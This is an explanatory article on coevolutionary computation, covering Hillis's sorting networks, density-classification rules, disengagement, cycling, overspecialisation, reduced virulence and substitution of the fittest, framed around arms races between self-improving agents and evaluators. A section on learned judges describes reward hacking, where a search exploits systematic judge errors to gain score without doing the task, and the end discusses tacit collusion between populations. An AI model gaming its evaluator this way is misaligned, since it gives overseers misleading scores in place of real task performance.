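# What coevolutionary computation teaches about arms races between self-improving agents and their evaluators

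## How coevolution scores candidates against changing opponents

Coevolutionary computation is a branch of evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that imitate natural selection to design things such as programs, game strategies and robot controllers. A coevolutionary search scores each design against opponents or problems that are evolving at the same time, so the measure of quality changes during the search, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search keeps it fixed. Researchers took up the idea after 1990, when the computer scientist Daniel Hillis bred sorting procedures against evolving lists of numbers, and they soon found that such contests go wrong in a few recurring ways. In artificial intelligence, some self-improving agents of 2026 similarly face evaluators that change along with them.

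A candidate is the program, strategy, robot controller or AI agent being improved. A test is any input, problem or opponent used to measure a candidate. A verdict is the outcome when one candidate meets one test, such as pass or fail. The evaluator is whatever chooses the tests, issues the verdicts, or does both.

### Evolution against a fixed score

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates. In each generation, it scores every candidate and picks parents, favouring high scorers. It then copies the parents with small random changes (mutation), often after combining two of them (crossover), and replaces the old population with the offspring.

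*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on coevolution, gives a toy example in which an algorithm evolves strings to match the thesis's own 19-character title, using an alphabet of 53 characters. The population holds 100 strings, a string's score is the number of characters in the right place, and each character of a new string mutates with probability 0.02. The best string in the first, random generation had 4 characters right. By generation 11 the best had 11, and in generation 44 a string had all 19. By then the algorithm had tried about 4,500 of the 53¹⁹ (roughly 6 × 10³²) possible strings.

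Search is easy when the score already contains the answer, but few real problems come with such a score. To take Cartlidge's example, nobody can write down a formula for tennis ability, though anyone can see who won a match. An obvious substitute is to count victories against a fixed set of opponents, but this can fail in two ways. First, the set may be too easy or too hard for the players the search is producing, so they all get the same score. Even a set that separates beginners well stops being useful once every player can beat it. Second, the set may be unrepresentative. If all the opponents are right-handed, the search will favour players who do well against right-handers, and scores will rise without much improvement in tennis. Avoiding both faults requires knowing in advance what sort of players the search will produce, which Cartlidge argues is no easier than writing the missing formula.

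With a fixed score, the population also tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, even if much better designs exist.

### Letting the opponents evolve

Coevolution replaces a fixed set of opponents with one that evolves in response to the candidates. Cartlidge's definition requires this response. If opponents are drawn at random in every generation, the search is still ordinary evolution, because the candidates don't affect which opponents come next. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes coevolution as a method for problems where no scoring function is "present or known", so the algorithm must select candidates by the combined outcomes of many encounters.

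In the simplest version, members of a single population play each other. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Craig Reynolds evolved control programs for simulated vehicles this way, scoring each new player in games of tag against existing ones. If all *n* members of a population play each other, a generation takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches, or 4,950 for a population of 100, so Reynolds limited the number of opponents each player faced to save computing time.

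The other version has two populations, candidates and tests, which the literature often calls hosts and parasites. Candidates gain by passing tests, and tests gain by defeating candidates. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, note that two populations are the only workable choice when the sides are different kinds of object, such as a sorting procedure and a list. When both sides play the same game, a single population can avoid the problems that arise when one side becomes much stronger than the other.

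Benford and Lehre also prove that evolving the opponents can greatly reduce the number of games needed to find a perfect strategy, at least in one game built for the purpose. Two players go through *n* rounds. In each round the challenger sets one of two problems and the responder answers it. The players swap roles if the answer is wrong, and whoever is responder at the end wins. With high probability, the coevolutionary algorithm they study finds a perfect strategy within a number of games that grows roughly as *n*² (times a power of the logarithm of *n*). An evolutionary algorithm that uses only random opponents almost certainly needs a number that grows exponentially.

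Suppose a candidate has perfected its replies for the last 20 rounds. A random opponent can then beat it only by replying correctly 20 times in a row, which happens less than once in a million games. The candidate's play in earlier rounds therefore hardly affects its win rate, so selection has little basis for improving that play. An opponent that has also learned the last 20 rounds does punish earlier mistakes.

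### The table of verdicts

All of this fits in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each test. In the notation of *Discovery of Implicit Objectives by Compression of Interaction Matrix*, a function *g*(*s*, *t*) equals 1 if candidate *s* passes test *t* and 0 if it fails. One natural aim is then to find the candidate with the largest total over all possible tests. Here is an invented table with four of each:

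| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Candidate C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Candidate D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives a candidate's score, and each column shows how hard a test is. The simplest scheme rewards tests for being hard, so it ranks Test 4 highest because every candidate fails it. But Test 4 is useless for selection, and so is Test 1, because neither separates any candidate from any other. Researchers say that a test makes a distinction when one candidate passes it and another fails. Tests 2 and 3 each make four distinctions, because each separates the two candidates that pass from the two that fail, which gives four pairs.

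In practice the full table is far too large to fill in, so a coevolutionary algorithm works from a few columns at a time. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured how this affects scoring on a problem with only 512 possible tests. Their test population held 64 tests, and they compared each candidate's score on the current tests with its true score on all 512. In some generations of single runs the correlation between the two was negative, meaning that the candidates the algorithm preferred tended to be the worse ones. Even so, for the same number of verdicts, all four coevolutionary methods they tried found better candidates than an algorithm that scored candidates perfectly by running every test every time, because using fewer tests left enough computing time for many more generations.

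### What a steady win rate can hide

A score that depends on the current opponents is called relative fitness, and it is easy to misread. Suppose each player in a game has a skill between 0 and 100, and the player with the higher skill always wins. The algorithm receives only the wins and losses. The invented figures below show a typical candidate from each of five generations and the four opponents it meets.

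| Generation | Candidate's true skill | Opponents' true skills | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12, 17, 24, 29 | 50% |
| 2 | 35 | 28, 31, 38, 44 | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 41, 47, 53, 60 | 50% |
| 4 | 38 | 30, 36, 41, 45 | 50% |
| 5 | 22 | 15, 20, 25, 31 | 50% |

The candidate's skill more than doubles and then falls almost back to where it began, while its win rate stays the same. Both sides could decline together if most mutations are harmful and four matches are too few to weed them out. If the last four opponents had slipped to skill levels of 9, 12, 16 and 31, the candidate's win rate would even have risen to 75% as its skill fell to 22. The change shows up only in matches across generations. The candidate from generation 3 would beat all four opponents from generation 5, and the candidate from generation 5 would lose to all four opponents from generation 3.

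Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless" because the points are scored against different opponents and so do not measure the same thing.

A candidate's score against changing opponents can stay constant while its skill rises or falls. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, used a game in which each player is a string of 100 bits and its skill is the number of ones. Two populations compete, and the algorithm is given only which of two strings has more ones. In one run, they biased mutation towards ones in the parasites and towards zeros in the hosts. Selection raised the skill of both populations to about 50 by generation 150. Then every parasite came to beat every host. After that, the hosts always scored 0 while their skill sank to about 25, and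 the parasites always scored 1 while their skill drifted up to about 75.

School exams raise the same difficulty. A-level pass rates in England and Wales had risen for 21 years in a row by 2003, but Cartlidge observes that pass rates alone cannot show whether students had improved or the exams had become easier, because the exams changed as teaching did. Cartlidge suggests having a small group of students each year sit the same secret exam.

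A related idea in biology is the Red Queen hypothesis, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 after finding that species in a given group go extinct at a constant rate, as if long evolution had made them no safer. He argued that when one species advances, it worsens its rivals' environment, and they adapt in turn. All of them must therefore keep adapting just to keep up, like the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in place.

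### Four failures and three groups of remedies

In cycling, a population returns to earlier strategies even though every step looked like an improvement. This is a particular danger when strategies are intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) describes a population that "chases its own tail". In overspecialisation, also called focusing, candidates improve only on the abilities that current tests measure and lose the others. For example, tennis players who win by hitting harder may lose their agility and stamina over many generations.

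Disengagement occurs when one side wins or loses every encounter, so that scores no longer distinguish its members and selection has no differences to act on. This happened to the bit strings. In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle into weak behaviour that neither gains by changing. For example, two populations of chess players could each deliberately lose every game as black and collect half the points without learning any chess. Disengagement shows in the scores, which go to one extreme or the other. A win rate near 50%, however, can occur in a mediocre stable state, during cycling or during steady progress.

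The remedies that matter most here fall into three groups. An archive is a store of past candidates or tests that the algorithm uses in later evaluation. The simplest archive, the hall of fame, keeps the best individual of each past generation. Pareto comparison compares candidates test by test instead of adding their verdicts into a single total. One candidate Pareto-dominates another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In the table of verdicts, C dominates A, B and D, but neither A nor B dominates the other, because each passes a test the other fails.

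A solution concept is a rule stating which candidates, or sets of candidates, count as solutions. The rule might require the best average score over all possible tests, or a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Given such a rule, some archives can guarantee monotonic progress, meaning that the reported solution never gets worse by that rule. Yo and de Jong caution that a good solution may still take infeasibly long to reach, because the guarantee sets no minimum speed.

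There are other methods. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge list several that keep separate subpopulations or reduce the reward for being unbeatable, mostly to prevent disengagement.

### Exact verdicts and fallible ones

These remedies determine which rows and columns to keep and how to compare them, but they assume that the entries in the table are correct. This is reasonable in most classical work, where a fixed rule determines each result, such as whether a list is sorted or who won a game, and only the choice of tests adapts. Dice or other chance events may affect a single result, but playing more games averages them out.

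Much current AI work uses a learned judge to score outputs. This is typically a model trained to predict whether a person would approve of an answer or whether a piece of work is correct. The judge can be wrong, and its errors are systematic. If a certain style of answer fools it once, that style will probably fool it again, so judging the answer again does not correct the error. A search that favours high scores will tend to find that style and spread it. Gaining score by exploiting errors in the evaluator instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

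A single wrong entry can distort which candidates and tests an archive keeps. Suppose a judge mistakenly passes Candidate D on Test 4. D is the weakest of the four, but it is now the only one to pass that test, so C no longer dominates it. An archive based on Pareto comparison would keep D until some rival also passed Test 4, whether or not the rival deserved to. The archive might well keep Test 4 too, since the test now appears to tell candidates apart. Adding more tests does not fix the problem if the same judge marks them.

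One response is to anchor the evaluator to a fixed set of trusted labels or checks that it cannot change. Cartlidge's secret exam would serve the same purpose for schools. But fixed tests saturate or have quirks that a search can exploit, which is why people turned to coevolution. This leaves open whether evaluators that adapt can keep pace with candidates that search against them, and how anyone could tell if the scores alone are not enough.

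## Sorting networks and cellular automata: evolving the test cases

Hillis's 1990 experiment was the first in which evolving tests helped with a problem that people had worked on for decades. Researchers then tried evolving tests for another problem, density classification, but many of those attempts failed. The tests became so hard that nearly every candidate failed them, and the results therefore no longer guided the search toward better candidates.

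### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a series of comparisons in a fixed order. Each comparison looks at two positions in a list and swaps the numbers there if the first is larger. Cartlidge gives a network that sorts any list of four numbers by comparing positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3 again. If the list is 4, 9, 8, 2, the first two comparisons produce 4, 8, 9, 2 and then 2, 8, 9, 4. The third changes nothing, and the last two produce 2, 8, 4, 9 and then 2, 4, 8, 9.

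The aim is to sort every possible list with as few comparisons as possible. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, studied the case of 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that none could be shorter. Others found networks with 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found one with 60, which was still the record in 1990. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove whether a network for 16 numbers works.

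Each of Hillis's candidates had 60 slots, and each slot held two versions of a comparison, much as an animal carries two copies of a gene. The network made the comparison once if the versions agreed and made both if they differed, so it could have from 60 to 120 comparisons and became shorter as more pairs came to agree. Hillis wanted to allow longer networks during the search because shortening a network that works may be easier than repairing a short one that doesn't. Most of the best networks then known begin with the same 32 comparisons, so he gave the search a large head start by beginning every candidate with those and filling in only the rest at random.

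The 65,536 candidates occupied a grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each generation the better-scoring half bred, mostly with near neighbours, and offspring took their parents' places, so related networks stayed close together. In the first set of runs, a candidate's score was the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly. The best network found in these runs, which lasted up to 5,000 generations, had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 network.

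Hillis saw two reasons for this. The population settled on a few reasonable designs that had to get worse before they could get better. Most of the testing was also wasted, because after the first few generations almost every viable network sorted most of the lists.

He then added a second population to the same grid, in which each member was a set of 10 to 20 lists. Each set was tested only against the network at its location. The network scored by sorting the lists, and the set scored one point for every list the network failed to sort. Both populations bred in the same way. Whenever an imperfect design became common, lists that exposed its flaw became common too. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons.

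| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Green, 1969 (best known in 1990) | 60 |
| Hillis, random lists | 65 |
| Hillis, evolving lists | 61 |

Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with evolving lists were still changing after tens of thousands. Hillis reports that the evolving lists gave consistently better and faster results, but he calls the findings preliminary. He gives the best network from each set-up without saying how many runs he made, so we can't tell from the gap between 65 and 61 how much evolving the lists usually helps. The runs with evolving lists could also go on longer because each network had to sort only a few lists per generation.

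Finding the smallest sorting networks has stayed hard. As late as 2011, Valsalam and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks* could list proven minimum sizes only for networks of up to eight inputs.

### Density classification

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In density classification, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the rule has to turn the whole row into 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and into 0s otherwise. A program that could count the 1s would do this easily, but a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its three neighbours on each side, so information about the majority has to travel through the row.

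In the standard version, 149 cells form a ring. A candidate rule is a table of 128 bits, one for each of the 2⁷ possible neighbourhoods. A test is a starting row, and the candidate passes if the row settles into the right uniform state. In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no such rule can classify rows of every length without error.

*A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (Pagie and Mitchell, 2002) describes three kinds of rule that evolution tends to find in turn. A default rule always gives the same answer and is right about half the time. A block-expanding rule might answer 0 unless the row contains a long run of 1s, which then spreads around the ring. Such rules classify between 55% and 72% of random rows correctly. Particle rules, the best kind, use moving boundaries between patterned regions to carry information over long distances, and classify 72% or more correctly.

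Tests have a large advantage here because a few mutations are enough to make a row with 74 ones and 75 zeros, which is about as hard as a row can be. Cartlidge describes how evolving tests approach an even split, where rules have the most difficulty. Pagie and Mitchell describe a second problem in the earlier studies, cycling. When most tests have a majority of 0s, rules that always answer 0 take over. Tests with a majority of 1s then defeat them and spread, rules that always answer 1 take over in turn, and the cycle repeats. Paredis (1997), in *Coevolving Cellular Automata*, escaped the cycle by replacing the evolving tests with random ones, which amounts to giving up on coevolution.

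In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) kept the tests evolving but limited how far selection could favour tests that were too hard for the current rules. Their best rule correctly classified 86% of random 149-cell rows. Ferreira (2002) later worked out the logical formulas behind two of their rules, and calls both significantly better than any earlier rule.

It is less clear that the evolving tests caused the improvement. Juillé and Pollack also used resource sharing, in which the candidates that pass a test split a fixed reward, so passing a test that few others pass is worth more. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000) re-examined the result and attributed much of the improvement to resource sharing. Pagie and Mitchell also point out that Juillé and Pollack's runs with very high success rates used orders of magnitude more computing power than most other studies.

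Pagie and Mitchell's own comparison is cleaner, because only the source of the tests differed. In one version the starting rows evolved, and in the other the program generated new rows every generation, with all proportions of 1s equally likely. In both, they put 900 rules and 900 starting rows on a 30-by-30 grid and scored each rule on the nine rows at its own site and the eight surrounding sites. They ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations.

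To stop the evolving rows from becoming too hard, they used a scoring function that Pagie had developed with Paulien Hogeweg. A row scores zero if the rule at its site classifies it correctly. Otherwise, its score is the distance between its share of 1s and one half. Rows farther from one half are easier to classify, so the highest score goes to the easiest row that the rule still gets wrong. A misclassified row with 60 ones, for example, scores 29 times as much as one with 74.

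| Source of the tests | Runs (of 100) that found a particle rule |
|---|---|
| Rows evolve | 86 |
| Only the share of 1s evolves | 23 |
| New random rows each generation | 2 |

In the middle version, only a row's share of 1s could evolve, and the program generated a random row with that share. The drop from 86 to 23 indicates that the exact pattern of the row mattered a great deal. While block-expanding rules led, many evolved rows contained what Pagie and Mitchell call deceptive blocks, such as a long run of 1s in a row of mostly 0s. These rows defeated block-expanding rules and so favoured the particle rules that could cope with them.

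But while evolving whole rows produced good rules more often, those rules were slightly less accurate. The best particle rules averaged 76% on random rows when whole rows evolved and 80% when only the share of 1s did. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rules evolved with whole rows had adapted to the peculiar rows they were repeatedly tested on. They tested five rules from the last generation of one run on all the earlier tests. The five did better on rows with deceptive blocks than on random rows with the same share of 1s, so they had apparently come to use the blocks as a clue to the right answer. They did worse on rows from later in the run than on random ones.

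### What the grid contributes

Hillis's two set-ups and Pagie and Mitchell's three all used a grid, so the grid alone cannot explain why evolving tests did better. It may still have been necessary. In an earlier, similar model of density classification, Pagie and Hogeweg found that the populations cycled when they kept shuffling the individuals around the grid. When the individuals stayed in place, different kinds of rule and test survived in different places, and good rules evolved. This evidence suggests that the large gain comes from combining evolving tests with local contact.

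A grid does not always help. In Cartlidge's later experiments with sorting networks, it increased the tests' advantage. The same families of lists and networks met generation after generation, so the lists could specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses.

### How the two sides lose contact

Disengagement can happen without any sudden change, because selection itself removes the tests that show which candidates are better. Suppose 17 out of 20 tests defeat every candidate, while the other three defeat most candidates but not all. Only those three distinguish between candidates, yet they have the lowest scores. If the algorithm picks each parent by drawing two tests at random and keeping the higher scorer, one of the three becomes a parent only if both draws land among them. The chance of that is (3/20)², or about 2%, so the share of useful tests falls from 15% to about 2% in a single generation,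 apart from any that mutation creates.

Soon every candidate fails every test. All candidates then have the same score, and so do all tests, so the algorithm in effect chooses parents at random. Selection no longer removes harmful mutations, and they build up in both populations. Selection can resume only if chance mutations produce a candidate that passes some test, which becomes less likely as the populations drift apart.

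All this is more likely because the problem itself lets the lists adapt faster than the networks. A random series of comparisons almost never sorts, whereas almost any random list is out of order. When networks learn to sort some of the current lists, a small change to a list may defeat them again. The networks may then need many generations to adapt, and by that time the new lists can have taken over the population of lists.

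The advantage can also change sides during a run, and even complete success by the networks can lead to disengagement. Once the networks sort every list, no list can score, and the lists begin to drift. Cartlidge expects the lists to become easier, which would let damaged networks pass too, and the networks could then get worse again.

Evolving tests become worse than random ones when they disengage, meaning that they no longer distinguish between candidates. Cartlidge compared the two in the bit-string game described earlier. Candidates facing random opponents had about 60 ones out of 100, because a few of those opponents happened to be at the right difficulty. Candidates in a run that stayed engaged had roughly 90. Disengaged candidates drifted to about 50, the number that mutation alone produces.

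### Reduced virulence

*Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) proposed, as a general remedy, no longer giving the highest reward to tests that win every time. The idea came from parasites. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its rabbits, killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains later spread because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to pass on the virus.

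The method, called reduced virulence, first divides each test's win rate by that of the best test in the same generation. This gives a number *x* between 0 and 1. The test's score for selection is then

*f*(*x*) = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where the user chooses *v*, the virulence, between 0.5 and 1. (Cartlidge's thesis writes λ for *v*.) The same formula can be written as 1 − (1 − *x*/*v*)², which makes it easier to see that the score peaks at 1 when *x* = *v* and falls off equally on both sides.

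| Relative win rate *x* | Score, *v* = 1 | Score, *v* = 0.75 | Score, *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With *v* = 1, harder tests always score higher, as in ordinary coevolution. With *v* = 0.75, the best test of the generation scores 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625 = 0.89, and a test that wins three-quarters as often scores 1. Many algorithms select by rank, so even this small difference is enough to put the less successful test first. With *v* = 0.5, the best test scores 0. The target depends on the current best, so if the best test wins only 60% of its matches, *v* = 0.5 gives the highest score to tests that win 30%. Some language-model systems use a similar reward that peaks when a solver succeeds on half of its attempts.

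Cartlidge also considered rewarding tests directly for spreading out the candidates' scores, which is similar to how later archive methods reward distinctions. He preferred the formula because it usually takes less computation and because *v* can be set to suit the problem.

The first experiments used the bit-string game with 25 candidates and 25 tests. A mutated bit became a 1 half the time in candidates but 90% of the time in tests, which gave the tests a large built-in advantage. In a typical run with *v* = 1, the two sides disengaged permanently within 50 generations. With *v* = 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged throughout, and both reached a higher level than mutation alone would have produced.

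Lowering *v* after the populations had disengaged made no difference, because every test then has *x* = 1 and so gets the same score whatever *v* is. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting the two populations far apart and measuring how long they took to meet, which was the same for all three values of *v*.

Easier tests also reduce improvement. To measure this effect, Cartlidge let a single population play against itself, which kept it from disengaging. After 600 generations, strings averaged 99.1% ones with *v* = 1, 94.8% with *v* = 0.75 and 75.1% with *v* = 0.5. So when there is no risk of disengagement, the hardest tests give the best results. The best setting is the highest *v* that still prevents disengagement, and nobody knows that value in advance.

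Cartlidge used a coin-toss game to show that reduced virulence also has a different effect from resource sharing. Depending on the toss, a candidate had to match either the heads or the tails in its opponent's string. Resource sharing alone split the candidates into two groups of specialists, one for each outcome. With *v* = 0.5 and no sharing, the candidates became generalists that could win some games whichever way the coin landed.

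The experiment closest to Hillis's work used networks of 45 comparisons to sort lists of 13 numbers, without the helpful start Hillis gave his networks. Each network faced a set of 40 lists, and Cartlidge ran each condition 30 times, with populations of 25 to 225. Without a grid, ordinary coevolution (*v* = 1) did no better than random lists until the population reached 100. Settings of *v* = 0.75 and 0.5 did significantly better than both, especially in small populations. On a grid, they did better at every population size. They also beat the phantom parasite, an earlier remedy by Christopher Rosin that slightly lowers the score of any test that wins every match.

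This fits the idea that disengagement was holding ordinary coevolution back, since disengagement happens more easily in small populations. Cartlidge calls the results suggestive but not conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse. Hillis's population was hundreds of times larger than Cartlidge's largest, which may have helped him succeed by protecting it from disengagement.

### Substitution of the fittest

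Having to choose *v* is a weakness, particularly since the advantage may shift during a run. In 2011 Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud published a version that adjusts *v* automatically, raising it when the tests' average score is below a target of 0.56 and lowering it when the average is above. This replaces one setting with three: the target, the speed of adjustment and the weight given to earlier adjustments.

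Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, proposed a method with no settings to tune. It measures the gap δ between the two populations' average win rates. If the gap has grown since the last generation, the method slows down the leading population and speeds up the other. In a population of *n*, it replaces *n*δ^(1/δ) members, rounded up. It replaces the worst members of the weaker population with copies of its best, and does the reverse in the stronger population. It then adds δ to every score in the weaker population and subtracts δ from every score in the stronger one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.

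With 25 members and a gap of 0.5, the formula gives 25 × 0.5² = 6.25, so the method replaces seven members on each side. With a gap of 0.3, it replaces only one. With a gap of 1, it replaces all 25 members with themselves, which changes nothing, so it can't re-engage fully disengaged populations either.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested substitution of the fittest on the bit-string game with many combinations of mutation bias, running each combination 50 times. Under 38 combinations, the method kept the populations in contact for 1,000 generations in every trial. The self-adjusting version of reduced virulence did so under 12. The comparison put this older method at a disadvantage, because its designers had tuned it for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases.

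Better contact did not lead to better candidates. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022) ran a larger comparison, with 100 trials for each of 55 combinations, that included reduced virulence with a fixed *v*.

| Method | Combinations with contact in every trial | Combinations with a perfect candidate in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |
| Self-adjusting virulence | 22 | 16 |
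| Fixed virulence | 11 | 18 |

Fixed virulence was the worst at keeping the two sides in contact but, by a small margin, the most reliable at finding a perfect string. In some runs with self-adjusting virulence, the sides lost contact only after a perfect string had appeared, so the loss did not harm the result. Keeping the sides in contact is useful only when it leads to better candidates, and in this game the extra contact did not.

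The 2021 paper also notes that when one member of the stronger population gets far ahead, the method may suddenly wipe out that member's whole line of descent. The paper warns that such sudden changes could themselves cause disengagement on realistic problems, and it tests the method only on a toy game.

Their 2022 paper applies these remedies to a system that recommends meals and exercise. One population started from a user's data and preferences and the other from random plans, which gave the first a clear advantage. Substitution of the fittest found acceptable plans with populations of 130, while coevolution without any remedy needed 260. Contact and quality again diverged, with self-adjusting virulence keeping contact more reliably but finding worse plans. This problem also had a fixed formula for each plan's error, so it did not need coevolution to make up for a missing measure of quality.

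Other search methods have since found better rules for density classification than the early coevolved ones. Wolz and de Oliveira combined several evolutionary techniques in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces* and found a few thousand rules better than the previous record.

### Generative adversarial networks

The same difficulty arose in generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One neural network, the generator, makes images from random numbers, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from how the discriminator's output would change if the image changed slightly. In the original formulation, this signal is proportional to the probability the discriminator gives to a generated image being real. At 0.1% it is 500 times weaker than at 50%, so a discriminator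 that is too good leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested a different objective for the generator to strengthen the signal early in training. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the probability with a graded score designed to stay informative even when the discriminator is well trained. Unlike reduced virulence, which makes the opponent easier, this method keeps the opponent strong and gets more information from each score. Since the early 2020s, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and need no opponent, have largely replaced these networks in image generation.

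## Small games that expose cycling, overspecialisation and tacit collusion

When coevolution fails on a problem as complicated as sorting, it is hard to tell which of several causes was responsible. In 2001 Watson and Pollack published three games that are simple enough to follow step by step. A player consists of one or more numbers, and higher numbers are better. The experimenter can measure a player's true quality by adding up its numbers, but the algorithm receives only the winner of each contest.

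### Three ways to compare numbers

In the first game, each player is a single number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The bit-string game in Cartlidge's experiments is a version of this one. In the other two games, a player has several numbers, but each contest compares only one. The second game uses the number on which the two players differ most, and the third uses the one on which they differ least. Suppose (1, 6) meets (4, 5). They differ by 3 on the first number and by 1 on the second, so (4, 5) wins in the second game and (1, 6) wins in the third.

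Noble's lecture notes *Co-evolutionary Design II* describe what happened when Watson and Pollack ran the games. The first game had two populations of 25, and each player's score came from contests with members of the other. In the other two games, each player had ten numbers, each at most 10.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| One number, 15 opponents per player | Both populations reached the maximum |
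| One number, 1 opponent per player | The populations disengaged again and again |
| Ten numbers, compared where players differ most | Players specialised in a few numbers at a time |
| Ten numbers, compared where players differ least | True quality sometimes fell under selection |

A player's score can take 16 values against 15 opponents, but only 0 or 1 against a single opponent. One contest gives selection very little information about which players are better, so one population can more easily get far ahead of the other.

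The results of the other two games follow from their rules. In the game decided by the largest difference, a player with one 10 and nine 2s (a total of 28) beats a player with ten 5s (a total of 50), because they differ by 5 on the first number and by only 3 on the rest. One very high number is therefore worth more than all-round strength. In the game decided by the smallest difference, a player with one 6 and nine 1s beats a player with one 5 and nine 10s, although the totals are 15 and 95. Noble points out that the falls in quality in this game came from selection favouring worse players, not from random drift.

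### How selection can go round in a circle

The three players *a* = (1, 6), *b* = (4, 5) and *c* = (2, 4) are enough to show that the third game is intransitive.

| Contest | Difference on first number | Difference on second number | Compared on | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 3 | 1 | Second | *a* (6 to 5) |
| *b* against *c* | 2 | 1 | Second | *b* (5 to 4) |
| *c* against *a* | 1 | 2 | First | *c* (2 to 1) |

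Suppose every member of a population is a copy of *a*. If a mutation produces *c*, then *c* beats everyone it meets and takes over. Then *b* can take over from *c*, and *a* from *b*, which returns the population to where it started. Every newcomer beat the players it replaced, but the true quality of the population went from 7 to 6 to 9 and back to 7, so selection replaced *b*, the best of the three players, with a worse one.

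Biologists have found the same pattern in nature. Cartlidge explains that among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males and mate with their females. Yellow-throated males sneak past orange ones, whose territories are too large to guard well, but not past blue ones, which stay close to their mates. Sinervo and Lively (1996) followed the lizards for six years and saw the three types become more and less common in turn.

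A population can also cycle because it forgets. A player gains only by beating its contemporaries, so if none of them tests a particular skill, mutations can destroy that skill without lowering the player's score. When an opponent appears that does test it, the population has to evolve that skill again.

### Overspecialisation without any loops

Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack used a number game called Compare-on-One to study this kind of forgetting. Candidates and tests are both lists of numbers, and each test checks only the position of its own largest number. A candidate passes if its number in that position is at least as large as the test's. Here are two candidates and two tests, both of which check the first number:

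| | Test (7, 2) | Test (5, 1) | Passes | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate (7, 1) | Pass | Pass | 2 | 8 |
| Candidate (6, 6) | Fail | Pass | 1 | 12 |

Selection favours (7, 1), the narrower and worse candidate. As long as every test checks only the first number, a candidate's second number can fall without making it lose any contests.

Once that decay has left every candidate at (7, 1), a test as weak as (1, 2) defeats them all, because it checks the second number, where they have only a 1. Such tests then spread, and candidates gain by raising their second number. If no test of the first number survives, that number can decay too. The populations may go back and forth this way for the whole run, relearning one skill while losing the other.

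A candidate can pass a test only if its largest number is at least as high as the test's. Wins therefore cannot form a loop, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, unless the players' largest numbers are all equal.

Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, compared overspecialisation and intransitivity experimentally in number games. To their surprise, overspecialisation in transitive games could cause more trouble than intransitivity. They also proved that each player in a large class of coevolution problems can be represented as a list of numbers, with higher numbers meaning better performance, so results from number games are more widely relevant than the games' simplicity suggests. In a real problem, though, the list may be very long, and nobody knows in advance what its numbers represent.

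A wider variety of opponents may help. Noble describes an argument from biology by Seth Bullock. Some species adapt to a single opponent. For example, a cuckoo's eggs come to resemble its host's, and the host gets better at spotting them. Other species face many different enemies at once. Crustaceans evolved hard shells in response to predators that break shells in various ways, and a hard shell helps against most of them. Bullock considered the second kind of adaptation the better model for engineers, because adapting to one opponent tends to produce brittle designs.

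### Collusion without an agreement

A mediocre stable state can look as if the two sides have agreed to go easy on each other. In Cartlidge's example, chess players throw every game they play as black. A player who started trying as black would probably gain, since opponents used to easy wins have had no need to learn chess. The arrangement lasts only while small mutations fail to produce such a player.

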